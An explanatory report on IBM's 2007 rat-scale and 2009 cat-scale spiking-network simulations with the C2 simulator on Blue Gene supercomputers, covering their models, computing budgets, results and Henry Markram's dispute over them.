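# IBM's rat-scale and cat-scale cortical simulations on Blue Gene supercomputers

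## The 2007 rat-scale simulation and how it worked

In November 2007 a group at IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose, California, reported that it had run a network of simplified model neurons as large as the cerebral cortex of a rat. The cortex is the thin outer sheet of a mammal's brain and handles much of perception, planning and voluntary movement. In 2009 the same group ran a network the size of a cat's cortex. Both runs used a program called C2 on IBM Blue Gene supercomputers. The second run won a Gordon Bell Prize, one of the main awards in supercomputing, according to Berkeley Lab, but the neuroscientist Henry Markram called it a hoax. IBM also forecast a human-scale run for 2019. People remember the two simulations mainly for the dispute and the forecast, which also make them a good test of whether growth in computing power can predict when brain simulation will arrive.

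"Rat-scale" means that the network had about as many neurons, and connections between them, as a rat's cortex. The term does not describe the network's behaviour or biological detail, and Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM group, said from the start that the network was not a rat brain.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other cells and sometimes sends out one of its own. Inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites. If enough arrive close together, the voltage across the cell's membrane shoots up and drops back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. Signals cross a synapse in one direction, so each synapse has a sending (presynaptic) neuron and a receiving (postsynaptic) neuron. Spikes from an excitatory neuron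 make the receiving cells more likely to spike, and spikes from an inhibitory neuron make them less likely to. Each synapse has a strength, which changes with use. Most neuroscientists think learning and memory depend on those changes.

Anyone who simulates neurons has to decide how much of each cell's structure to model. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell's branches into many electrical segments and calculates the current flowing between them. A point neuron omits the branches and gives the whole cell a single voltage. Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012), in *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, say the choice depends on the scientific question. Researchers need many compartments if they suspect that the spread of voltage along the branches, or the chemistry inside the cell, is decisive. Those who study the dynamics of large networks usually need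 only one or a few.

Simulating neurons with realistic structure takes far more computing power. A much later simulation of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku modelled about 10 million such neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. It had less than a fifth of the neurons and about a seventeenth of the synapses in IBM's rat-scale network, though Fugaku is several thousand times faster than the machine IBM used in 2007.

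### The model neuron and its learning rule

IBM chose point neurons. Ananthanarayanan and Modha (2007), in *Anatomy of a cortical simulator*, call them "phenomenological, single-compartment models". Phenomenological here means that the equations imitate the firing patterns of real cells without representing the ion channels that produce them. For their mouse-scale runs earlier the same year the two researchers took their neuron from a 2004 paper by Eugene Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman, which they cite in *Scaling, Stability, and Synchronization in Mouse-sized (and Larger) Cortical Simulations* (2007). The rat-scale network very probably used the same neuron or a close relative. In its best-known form, Izhikevich's model has two equations and a reset:

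dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

when v reaches 30: v becomes c, and u becomes u + d

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, time is in milliseconds, I is the input arriving through the synapses, and u is a slower "recovery" variable that pulls the voltage back down. With a typical value of 0.2 for b and no input, v rests at −70. If a quick push takes v past about −55, the squared term outgrows the other terms and the voltage rises faster and faster. At 30 the program records a spike and applies the reset. Different values of a, b, c and d produce cells that fire steadily, in bursts or very rapidly, so the same two equations can model both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Because they treat each neuron as a single point, they cannot represent where on the cell an input arrives.

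The strengths of the synapses changed according to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. If the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving one, the synapse grows stronger. If the order is reversed, it grows weaker. With Δt for the time of the receiver's spike minus the time of the sender's, the common textbook version is:

Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

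Δw is the change in strength. The two A's set its largest possible size, and the two τ's, often around 20 milliseconds, set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. Modellers usually add a ceiling so that excitatory synapses cannot grow without limit. C2's version may have differed in detail, since Modha (2007), in *FAQs and Summary*, describes the STDP models only as "carefully selected". In their mouse-scale report, the IBM researchers cite a 1997 experiment for the rule. Its first author is Henry Markram, who later attacked the cat-scale run.

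### What C2 did at each tick

Time in C2 advanced in ticks of 1 millisecond. The program spread the neurons over the machine's processors, roughly 1,700 to each in the rat-scale run, and at every tick it went through the same cycle:

1. Each processor updates the voltage and recovery variable of every neuron it holds, whether or not any input has arrived.
2. If a neuron fires, the program visits the synapses that feed into that neuron and adjusts their strengths, because the receiving side of each of them has just spiked.
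3. The firing also creates an event for every synapse that the neuron sends to. The processor bundles events bound for the same destination into larger messages and passes them on.
4. Each event waits out a delay of between 1 and 20 milliseconds, which stands for the time a spike takes to travel along an axon.
5. When the delay is over, the synapse acts. It adds its strength to the input of the receiving neuron, and the program adjusts that strength again, this time because the sending side has spiked.

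C2 simulated neurons in a "clock-driven" way, updating them at every tick, and synapses in an "event-driven" way, updating them only when a neuron on either side fired. The event-driven method made the project feasible. In a rat-scale network whose neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs about two updates a second, one for each neuron it connects. Updating every synapse at every tick would have required 500 times as many updates, about 448 trillion per second of model time. To run in real time, IBM's machine could have spent only about a fifth of an arithmetic operation on each.

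Bundling had a similar effect on communication. Helias and colleagues describe a two-step scheme in which a collective operation synchronizes all processors once per tick, and pairs of processors then exchange messages directly, without waiting for one another. The shortest delay lasts a full tick, so no spike can affect another neuron within the tick that produced it, and the processors need to exchange spikes only once per tick.

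Helias and colleagues were well placed to judge C2 because they had built their own simulator, NEST, which similarly combines clock-driven neurons with event-driven synapses. They thought IBM had documented the message scheme well, but complained that it had released neither the simulator nor its source code. They also said the publications left out details needed to rebuild it, such as how the program finds and stores each neuron's targets. The timings for C2 therefore come from IBM alone. There is no particular reason to doubt them, and NEST later ran networks of comparable size on a Blue Gene machine. By default, however, NEST uses time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth as long as C2's.

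### Random wiring

Modha describes the connections in the rat-scale model only as "a certain random graph", with 80% of the neurons excitatory and 20% inhibitory. Nobody had a wiring diagram of a rat's cortex in 2007, and IBM did not try to approximate one. The mouse-scale report has more detail. For that simulation, Ananthanarayanan and Modha set up 32,768 groups of 500 neurons, with about 80% of the groups excitatory. Each group sent axons to 100 other groups picked at random, and each neuron made 80 synapses in each of those, for a total of 8,000 synapses per neuron. Excitatory groups had delays spread evenly between 1 and 20 milliseconds, while inhibitory groups had a fixed delay of 1 millisecond. They wrote that they did not intend this structure to capture the detailed anatomy of the mouse brain.

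Simulating a randomly wired network reveals little about biology, but it is in some ways the hardest case for a computer. Helias and colleagues note that a fully random network has no regularity that a program could use to compress the list of connections, and that any processor may have to communicate with any other, although random wiring does spread the work evenly. IBM's use of neuron groups reduced this communication. If a whole group sits on one processor, a spike has to reach at most 100 destinations instead of 8,000, and each copy serves 80 synapses.

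### The budget for a rat-scale network

The machine was a Blue Gene/L with 32,768 processors. Each had 256 megabytes of memory, for a total of 8 terabytes, and together they could perform 92 teraflop/s, or 92 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per second. Modha estimates what a rat-scale network would require of such a machine if it ran in real time with neurons firing at 1 hertz, an average of one spike per second. The network in the paper had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses. Other figures for the run are 56 and 58 million neurons, and Modha's estimate uses 448 billion synapses, which is 56 million neurons times 8,000 synapses each.

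Memory is the first constraint, because a simulation that has to fetch its data from disk will be far too slow. Each neuron has about 8,000 synapses, so synapses take up nearly all the space. Helias and colleagues put the memory for a neuron in NEST at around 1,000 bytes. At that rate, 55 million neurons would take up 55 gigabytes, less than 1% of the Blue Gene/L's total.

Synapses also account for most of the computation, though by a smaller margin. Updating 55 million neurons a thousand times a second takes 55 billion updates, while updating 448 billion synapses twice a second takes 896 billion, sixteen times as many. The gap widens as the network becomes more active, because synapse updates increase in proportion to the firing rate while neuron updates stay constant.

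The third demand is communication. Each spike has to reach 8,000 synapses, so at a firing rate of 1 hertz the network generates 448 billion spike messages per second before any bundling. Synapses account for most of all three demands because each neuron has thousands of them.

Modha derives three limits from these totals. A real-time simulation could use at most 16 bytes of memory per synapse, 175 operations per synapse per second and 66 bytes per spike message. Simple division gives higher figures for the first two. Dividing the machine's memory by 448 billion synapses gives almost 20 bytes per synapse, and dividing its peak speed by the same number gives about 205 operations per second. The message figure depends on what "node" means in the quoted bandwidth of 1.05 gigabytes per second "per node". It is 77 bytes if every processor counts as a node, and half that if two processors share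 a node, as they did in the Blue Gene/L design. On the first reading, all three limits are 14 to 20% below the results of division, perhaps to leave a margin for everything else the machine has to store and do, though Modha does not explain the gap.

The sixteen bytes for each synapse have to hold its strength, some indication of which neurons it connects, its delay, and whatever the program needs to remember about recent spikes. A detailed model of a synapse's chemistry would not fit, so the simulation used simple synapses partly because memory was limited. Modha openly acknowledges this, describing the rat-scale run as falling in the overlap between the detail neuroscientists would like and what a 2007 supercomputer could hold.

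### Nine seconds per second

Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, announced the result on 13 November at a conference in Reno, Nevada. C2 could simulate 1 second of model time in 9 seconds for each hertz of average firing rate. At 1 hertz the simulation ran nine times slower than real time, and at 5 hertz it would have taken about 45 seconds per model second. "Near real-time" in the IBM papers means within a factor of about ten at a low firing rate. This speed mattered to Modha because it is fast enough for "almost interactive" work, where a researcher changes a parameter, watches what happens and tries again.

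In those 9 seconds, the machine could in principle have performed over 1,800 operations per synapse, but each synapse needed only two updates. Helias and colleagues note that an STDP update takes only a few operations, so arithmetic was probably not the bottleneck, and most of the time must have gone into moving data through memory and between processors. They also note that supercomputer designers mostly aim for arithmetic speed, while network simulations need large memories and fast access to them. A forecast based only on operations per second can therefore be wrong even for neurons as simple as these.

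The rat-scale run came at the end of a year in which the simulations grew quickly. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) summarises a network that James Frye, Ananthanarayanan and Modha presented in February 2007. It was the size of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex and had 6,300 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 8,000 in a real mouse. Live Science's headline, *Computers Simulate 50 Percent of a Mouse Brain*, described this as half a brain, and the project later drew similar headlines. A network the size of the full mouse cortex followed the same month, along with a version that had twice as many synapses.

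| Network | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Processors | Memory | Slowdown per hertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of mouse cortex | 8 million | 6,300 | 4,096 | 1 TB | 10 |
| Mouse-scale | 16.4 million | 8,000 | 8,192 | 4 TB | 7 |
| Mouse-scale, double synapses | 16.4 million | 16,000 | 16,384 | 8 TB | 11 |
| Rat-scale | 55 million | about 8,000 | 32,768 | 8 TB | 9 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of synapses grew almost ninefold and the machine grew eightfold, while the slowdown barely changed. The last two networks had the same 8 terabytes of memory available, but the rat-scale one had about 1.7 times as many synapses. Unless the earlier run left much of its memory empty, better data structures account for much of that increase.

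The mouse-scale runs also give the clearest evidence of how much running time the synapses took. With STDP switched off and everything else the same, the slowdown per hertz fell from about 7 to about 3, so the learning rule alone took up more than half of the running time. Ananthanarayanan and Modha got these figures by running the model at about 5 hertz and dividing the slowdown by the firing rate. This somewhat understates the slowdown at a true 1 hertz, because neuron updates and the synchronisation at every tick take the same time however rarely the neurons fire.

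The mouse-scale report describes three modes of network activity. In the damped mode, activity died away. In the avalanche mode, it grew rapidly until a large share of all the neurons fired within the same millisecond. The sustained mode, between these two, had steady firing, but Ananthanarayanan and Modha found it "enormously difficult" to keep a network there. The two most important settings were the maximum synaptic strength and the probability of an outside stimulus strong enough on its own to make a neuron fire. When that probability was too low, raising the maximum strength moved the network directly from the damped mode to the avalanche mode.

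A heavy outside stimulus kept the networks stable. In the mouse-scale run, it reached every neuron 4 times a second, and the neurons fired an average of 4.95 times a second. In the version with double the synapses, both rates were 5 times a second. Most of the spikes in these runs, and perhaps nearly all in the second, were therefore responses to the stimulus. This does not affect a test of speed, since a spike takes the same amount of processing whatever caused it. The timings are therefore evidence about the simulator, but very weak evidence about how a cortex keeps itself active.

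## The 2009 cat-scale simulation on the Dawn supercomputer

For the cat-scale work, the IBM group used Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The Blue Gene/P was the successor to the Blue Gene/L. Dawn had 147,456 processors with 1 gigabyte of memory each, or 144 terabytes in all, eighteen times as much as the machine used for the rat-scale network. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Dawn's peak speed as 501 teraflop/s. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) reported two separate runs on Dawn in *The cat is out of the bag*. Three of the four authors, including Modha, worked at IBM Almaden, and the fourth, Horst Simon, was from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

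### The sponsors

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work through a programme called SyNAPSE that began in 2008. *IBM tries to computationally simulate a human brain* (Barak, 2009) puts the award for the programme's first phase at $16.1 million, shared by IBM and several university partners. DARPA wanted small, low-power chips that would adapt to their surroundings as a brain does, and its goal was a chip with 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses. Dawn, by contrast, drew 1,134 kilowatts. At that power, one second of model time in the faster of the two cat-scale runs, at a firing rate of 1 hertz, took about 26 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in a day.

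C2's role in the programme was to test chip designs before they were built. Modha (2009) explains that users could replace C2's standard neurons and synapses with models of proposed circuits, run a large network on the simulated hardware, and choose between designs by how the network behaved. IBM made two small prototype chips in 2011 and announced the main one, later known as TrueNorth, in 2014 (IBM, 2014). It had 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, and drew 70 milliwatts. It met the goal for neurons but had only 256 synapses per neuron instead of 10,000. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes a new simulator that IBM wrote for TrueNorth, so C2 probably had little direct part in the final design.

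The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, provided the computer time. Dawn was the first part of a larger machine, Sequoia. According to LLNL's *Procurement of next generation supercomputer gets under way*, Sequoia was meant to serve the agency's computing programme and "stockpile stewardship", the work of maintaining the weapons without test explosions. The agency had no particular need for a model of the cortex, but it needed to test Dawn, which Livermore was still installing in the spring of 2009. Michel McCoy, who directed the computing programme at Livermore, said that the runs helped to "shake out" Dawn's hardware and software because they used every node and all of the memory (Vu, 2009, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*).

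### Two networks

The group had already tried the new hardware on a smaller network in March 2009, using Shaheen, a Blue Gene/P that IBM shared with King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Shaheen had 32,768 processors and 32 terabytes of memory. C2 used it to simulate a network of 200 million neurons and 1.97 trillion synapses, about 1% of human scale. The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth of the step used in the rat-scale run.

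Dawn had four and a half times the processors and memory of Shaheen. The table compares the two runs on Dawn with the figures Ananthanarayanan and colleagues use for a real cat's cortex.

| | First run | Second run | Cat's cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.617 billion | 0.9 billion | 763 million |
| Synapses | 8.87 trillion | 9 trillion | 6.1 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,485 | 10,000 | about 8,000 |
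| Wiring | statistics from cat visual cortex | probabilistic | |
| Time step | 0.1 ms | 1 ms | |
| Slowdown per hertz | 643 | 83 | |

Both networks had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. The first had about twice as many neurons and 45% more synapses, and the second had 18% more neurons and 48% more synapses. The first was more biologically realistic, with wiring based on measurements and a finer time step. At a firing rate of 1 hertz, the first took almost 11 minutes to simulate one second of activity, while the second took less than a minute and a half.

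IBM publicised a single simulation with "1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses", figures that match neither run. They are either the second run's figures rounded up, or a rough average of the two runs' neuron counts with a synapse count higher than either run's. They also equal the neurons and synapses on exactly 1,000 of the chips that SyNAPSE aimed for, a comparison Modha makes in the announcement. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, repeats the rounded figures and gives the human total as 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. The 4.5% in the headline fits the second run for both neurons and synapses. The first run had about 8% of the human neurons and 4.4% of the synapses.

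The rounding is harmless, but treating the two runs as one is more misleading. Modha's announcement describes the cat-scale simulation as having "biologically realistic thalamocortical connectivity", which only the first run had, and a speed of 1/83 of real time, which only the second run reached. Vu calls the result "near real-time", although even the faster run had nine times the slowdown of the rat-scale one. The announcement also gives 8.61 trillion synapses for the first network, where the paper has 8.87 trillion. The paper's figure is probably right, since 1.617 billion neurons with 5,485 synapses each make 8.87 trillion.

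### What was new in C2

C2 still used point neurons and the same basic cycle of neuron updates, messages and synapse updates. One of the main changes was in what happened when a spike arrived. In the 2007 version a synapse simply added its strength to the receiving neuron's input. In a real neuron, the spike opens channels in the membrane, current flows through them for a while, and the size of the current depends on the receiving cell's voltage. The 2009 version imitated four types of channel that are common in the cortex. A standard way to write this is:

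I = Σ gₖ(Eₖ − v)

dgₖ/dt = −gₖ/τₖ between spikes

Here gₖ is the conductance of channel type k, which measures how easily current passes through it. Each arriving spike raises gₖ by the strength of the synapse, and gₖ then decays with time constant τₖ. Eₖ is the voltage towards which the channel pulls the cell. It is around 0 millivolts for excitatory channels and −70 or lower for inhibitory ones, so an excitatory input has less effect on a cell whose voltage is already high. Conductance decays within several milliseconds in the fast channel types and takes 100 or more in the slow ones. One of the slow excitatory types also passes little current unless the cell's voltage is raised. C2's equations may have differed in detail.

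These channels need little extra memory. All channels of one type on a neuron decay at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total for each type instead of a separate value for each of several thousand synapses. The channels mostly add computation, because the program has to update every total at every tick.

The first network also had more anatomical detail than its predecessors. The cortex has six layers, each with different kinds of cells and connections, and it receives most sensory signals through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. C2 now modelled both the layers and the thalamus. The wiring came from a statistical map of the cat's primary visual cortex by the neuroscientists Tom Binzegger, Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin. The map gives the typical number of synapses that one population of cells, such as the excitatory cells of layer 4, makes on another. The simulator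 picked connections at random to match those numbers, so the network had realistic averages, but its individual cells did not correspond to cells in any real cat.

The mouse-scale network was easy to divide among processors because its groups were uniform, so an equal share of neurons was also a roughly equal share of the work. A layered network is harder to divide because some populations have many more synapses than others, and some fire more often. If one processor gets too many of the busy cells, all the others have to wait for it at the end of every tick, and if it gets too many synapses, it runs out of memory. C2 therefore needed load balancing, which meant dividing the network so that each processor had about the same amount to store and to do.

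### Memory set the size

Dividing Dawn's memory by the number of synapses gives 17.9 bytes per synapse for the first run and 17.6 for the second. The figure for the March run on Shaheen is also 17.9. Modha had budgeted 16 bytes per synapse for the rat-scale network. If C2 still used about that much, the publicised 10 trillion synapses would not have fitted in Dawn's memory. The synapses in the two Dawn runs would have taken up about 90% of it, leaving the rest for the neurons, the messages and the program.

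A network with only a cat's 6.1 trillion synapses would have left a good part of Dawn unused. Fischetti lists 24,576 "processors" for the cat, which is two-thirds of the machine if he means Blue Gene/P nodes of four processors each. The group evidently made its networks as large as the computer could hold, and the cat was the familiar animal whose cortex those networks exceeded. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues write that the two simulations "effectively saturate the entire memory capacity" and refresh it at least once every simulated second. Because the program kept working through nearly everything it had stored, it could not have moved much of the network to slower disks.

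C2 could fill such a large machine because of its weak scaling, meaning how well running time holds steady when model and machine grow together. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call its weak scaling "nearly perfect". They describe its strong scaling, the speedup from adding processors while the model stays the same size, more modestly as "attractive". Ideally, doubling the processors would halve the running time. Spiking networks tend to fall short of that because the processors still have to synchronise just as often, however few neurons each holds. Each processor also has fewer spikes to send to any one destination, so bundling them into larger messages saves less. Good weak scaling allows a larger network on a larger machine, but bringing the second network up to real time would have required an 83-fold speedup at the same network size.

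Dawn had 18 times the memory of the machine used for the 2007 rat-scale run but only 5.4 times the peak speed. The second network on Dawn had the same 1-millisecond time step as the rat-scale run and about 20 times as many synapses. If running time depended only on the number of synapses and the peak speed, the slowdown per hertz would have risen from 9 to about 33. It rose to 83, about 2.5 times that estimate. The more elaborate synapses probably account for much of the difference, along with memory access and communication.

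The first run was slower still, mainly because of its finer time step. With 10,000 ticks per second of model time, its neurons needed about 16 trillion updates, almost as many as its synapses needed at a firing rate of 1 hertz. In the second run, neurons needed only 0.9 trillion updates, while synapses needed 18 trillion. The first run therefore had less than twice as many updates in total, but its slowdown was almost eight times as large. A neuron update, which has to advance the voltage and all the channel totals, presumably took much more computation than a synapse update.

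### What the network did

When the researchers stimulated the thalamocortical model, activity travelled from the thalamus to layers 4 and 6 of the cortex, then to layers 2, 3 and 5, while also spreading sideways within each layer. Different populations of cells responded after different delays, and the IBM group reported that these delays matched recordings from real cortex. Modha calls the pattern of spread "remarkably similar" to the one in experiments, but does not quantify the similarity.

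The model's overall activity also rose and fell at alpha frequencies (8 to 12 times a second) and gamma frequencies (above 30 times a second). Electrodes pick up both rhythms across large areas of mammalian cortex. In some simulations the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain often does in sleep or quiet waking.

These results are more interesting than the steady firing of the 2007 networks, which depended heavily on outside stimulation, but they are still fairly weak evidence that the model works like a cortex. Axons from the thalamus end mostly in layers 4 and 6, and the researchers had built that wiring in, so those layers were bound to respond early. The latencies depend on axon delays and channel time constants, which modellers also take from biology. Agreement with recordings is a useful check that the model's parts work together, but many different networks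 could pass it. Gamma rhythms, for example, arise in small networks in which excitatory and inhibitory cells drive each other. Modha's stronger argument for the simulator is that researchers could record from every neuron in the model at once, while experimental methods of the time could follow a few hundred brain regions at best.

The model lacked a real cortex's separate areas for vision, hearing, movement and other functions, and the long bundles of fibres that connect them. Modha says that the group was still working on both. This is a large omission, since Helias and colleagues say that about half of the inputs to a neuron in a cubic millimetre of cortex come from outside the local circuit. In effect, the first network repeated the local wiring of one visual area over a very large sheet.

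IBM hoped to get some of the long-range wiring from BlueMatter, an algorithm it had developed with Stanford University and announced on the same day. BlueMatter estimates the paths of fibre bundles in the living human brain from MRI scans that track the diffusion of water. The cat-scale simulation did not use BlueMatter, although news coverage often presented the two projects together. Using its data would have meant combining human long-range wiring with local wiring from cats.

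The model had no eyes, ears or body, and no task to perform. Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks.

IBM released a film with the announcement, showing the model's response to a pattern in the shape of the IBM logo. The letters stay recognisable as the activity travels through the layers, because neighbouring cells in one layer connect mainly to neighbouring cells in the next. Modha wrote in the caption, "It is NOT learning the IBM logo." Viewers might reasonably have assumed that it was, since the model's synapses could change with experience.

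### The announcement and the prize

IBM announced the simulation on 18 November 2009 at the SC09 supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. Its announcement, carried by Phys.org as *Computer Based on Insights From The Brain Moves Closer to Reality* (2009), described progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action". The same day, Adee (2009) reported in *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* that the simulation had more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain. The paper on the simulation makes that comparison only for the cortex. The simulation left out most of the structures beneath the cortex, as well as the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain with a very large number of small neurons.

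The next day the paper won its Gordon Bell Prize from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which lists the award under "Special Category", separate from the main prize. Modha explains that the committee may give a special award for achievement in a related area, such as price for performance, innovative techniques or unusual types of computation. Vu says the IBM and Berkeley team won for innovative techniques that brought "new levels of performance on a real application". The award therefore recognized how C2 used a supercomputer, and its criteria did not require the simulated neurons to behave like a cat's.

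## Henry Markram's attack and how its points hold up

Henry Markram was IBM's partner before he attacked it. He was a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, known for experiments on how the timing of spikes changes a synapse. C2's learning rule is based on that work. In 2005 EPFL signed an agreement with IBM to simulate brain tissue on a Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Markram called the project Blue Brain, after IBM's nickname, "Big Blue". In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung tells this history and says relations soured when Modha started a competing project at Almaden.

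Blue Brain simulated a small part of rodent cortex with multi-compartment neurons. According to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, the plan for the Lausanne machine was to simulate one to ten neurons on each of about 8,000 processors. C2 held roughly 1,700 neurons per processor on the same type of computer. Markram hoped to use simulation to find the roots of disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, autism and depression, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), while Modha was looking for principles that engineers could build into chips.

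Markram broke with IBM in 2007, when Modha announced the mouse-scale simulations. He later said that he had ended all neuroscience collaboration with the company over that claim, which he considered unethical.

### The letter

On 23 November 2009, five days after IBM announced the cat-scale simulation, Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to many reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) covered the message the next day, and a GitHub user, jbenet (2012), later posted the full text. In six numbered points, Markram called the work "a hoax and a PR stunt" and said that any competent group could have done it. He also said the network was "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than even an ant's brain.

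The letter is also remembered for a threat. *Cat-brain fever* (Adee, 2010) describes Markram as calling for Modha to be "strung up by his toes". According to Markram, Meyerson had used the phrase first, about the mouse-scale claim. Markram then used it himself, writing that he would have expected an ethics committee to string Modha up.

Markram expanded on the letter in a longer public statement, arguing that Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model IBM had used, had already run a network of 100 billion neurons in 2005. He also said that nobody had peer-reviewed IBM's paper and that the Gordon Bell committee had given it a prize almost as soon as IBM issued its press release.

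Neither IBM nor Modha seems to have published a direct reply. Burt's article includes no comment from the company. Modha's last blog post of 2009, about the prize, appeared four days before the letter. In July 2010, he celebrated an internal IBM award for the same paper in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award* (Modha, 2010), but did not mention Markram. This report therefore has to take IBM's side of the argument from what the company published before the letter and from a 2011 defence of its general approach.

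### Neurons without branches

Markram's main scientific complaint was that IBM's neurons were points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels. This is true, and IBM had never denied it; the group called its neurons "single-compartment" in both the 2007 paper and the 2009 announcement. Markram's figure for what was missing, "99.999% of the brain", has no calculation behind it. His description of the synapses as "totally trivial" fits the 2007 version of C2 better than the 2009 one, which simulated four types of channel.

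In 2011 the IBM group argued that the missing detail need not matter, because neurons communicate by spikes. In its view, a simulation that could predict the exact timing of every spike in a brain, in response to any stimulus, would have reproduced the brain's computation, whatever went on inside its model cells. The group was aware of the objection that nobody could get the spikes right without modelling branches, ion concentrations and proteins. It replied that nobody knows the right level of detail in advance, that too much detail wastes computing power and hides the principles, and that different groups should try different levels.

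This defence of point neurons is incomplete. A point neuron meets the thought experiment's standard only if it fires when the real cell would. IBM did not show that for the cat-scale network. It compared the delays and rhythms of whole populations of cells with recordings, which is a much looser test. There is also good reason to expect some failures, because the branches of many real neurons have channels that amplify inputs arriving close together. Several inputs on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell, whereas a point neuron responds the same way to both.

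Seung sees evidence on both sides. An even simpler model, in which a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, approximates many real neurons well but fails badly for some. He ranks IBM's neurons as more realistic than that model but less realistic than Blue Brain's.

Demanding more detail also raises the question of how much is enough. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that the field has no theory to identify the basic unit of cognition. Markram thinks it is the neuron, Olds said, but it could be the ion channels or the spines, the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit. In his longer statement, Markram faulted IBM for leaving out protein interactions, genes and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Blue Brain, which was then mainly a model of the electrical behaviour of neurons, also left out most of these.

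Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* suggests settling the matter by comparing the two models directly to see how much function the simplified neurons lose. IBM had not released C2, so outsiders could not have done this without IBM's help. Markram clearly needed the detail for his own purposes, since many drugs for brain disorders act on ion channels, but it was unnecessary for testing how large a network a supercomputer can hold.

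### Whether other software could have done it

Markram wrote that most parallel simulators could run such a network, naming NEST among others, and that his group could do it "this very second" on a machine like Dawn. The group had run tens of millions of point neurons as a benchmark about four years earlier.

Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not think other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory. He was also impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% from one processor core to another. Chandler had little reason to flatter IBM, because his university was a subcontractor to two of the company's competitors in the SyNAPSE programme.

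NEST's later history supports him. In 2012, after improvements aimed at the largest machines, Helias and colleagues reported that NEST could simulate about 10⁸ neurons and 10¹² synapses on Japan's K computer, roughly a tenth of the size of IBM's networks. NEST passed the cat-scale runs in 2013, also on K, with 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. Gizmodo reports that the run used 82,944 processors and about a petabyte of memory, seven times what Dawn had, and took 40 minutes to simulate one second. K's peak speed was also about twenty times Dawn's.

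Memory would have been the main obstacle in 2009. The NEST network used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, while C2 needed about 16 bytes per synapse. Since C2's networks already filled Dawn, a network of the same size would probably not have fitted in the 2013 version of NEST, and the 2009 version used memory even less efficiently. Communication is another difficulty. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) still identify exchanging spikes between a cluster's nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

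Markram himself once treated a billion point neurons as a distant goal. When a petaflop Blue Gene was still several years away, he told Computerwoche that such a machine could simulate nearly a billion "simple neurons". Dawn, with half a petaflop, simulated 0.9 billion in one network and 1.6 billion in the other. The Computerwoche article also described the 100 million simple neurons that Blue Brain's computer might simulate as about half the number in a rat's brain, the kind of comparison Markram later condemned.

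Markram was right that IBM had not discovered a new principle, and that others could run similar simulations on a large enough computer. But the NEST developers needed several more years to write comparable software, so C2 was a real technical advance.

### Izhikevich's 100 billion neurons

The comparison with Izhikevich looks more damaging. Izhikevich reports, in an account quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, that he finished the run on 27 October 2005. His network had 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, and represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres on each side and parts of the thalamus. It showed alpha and gamma rhythms, as IBM's network did four years later. It had about 60 times as many neurons and over 100 times as many synapses as the larger of IBM's two networks.

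One second of model time took 50 days on 27 processors, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. At that pace, a minute of activity would have taken more than eight years. IBM's faster run needed about 83 minutes to do the same at a firing rate of 1 hertz.

The two simulations also handled synapses differently. At 16 bytes each, 10¹⁵ synapses would fill 16 petabytes, over a hundred times Dawn's memory and far more than a small cluster could hold in 2005. Izhikevich's program avoided storing the connections by regenerating them at every time step, which works as long as they never change. Acamedia's *large brain simulations* confirms that the human-sized version had "no plasticity", so its synapses could not learn. C2 had to store a separate, changeable strength for every synapse.

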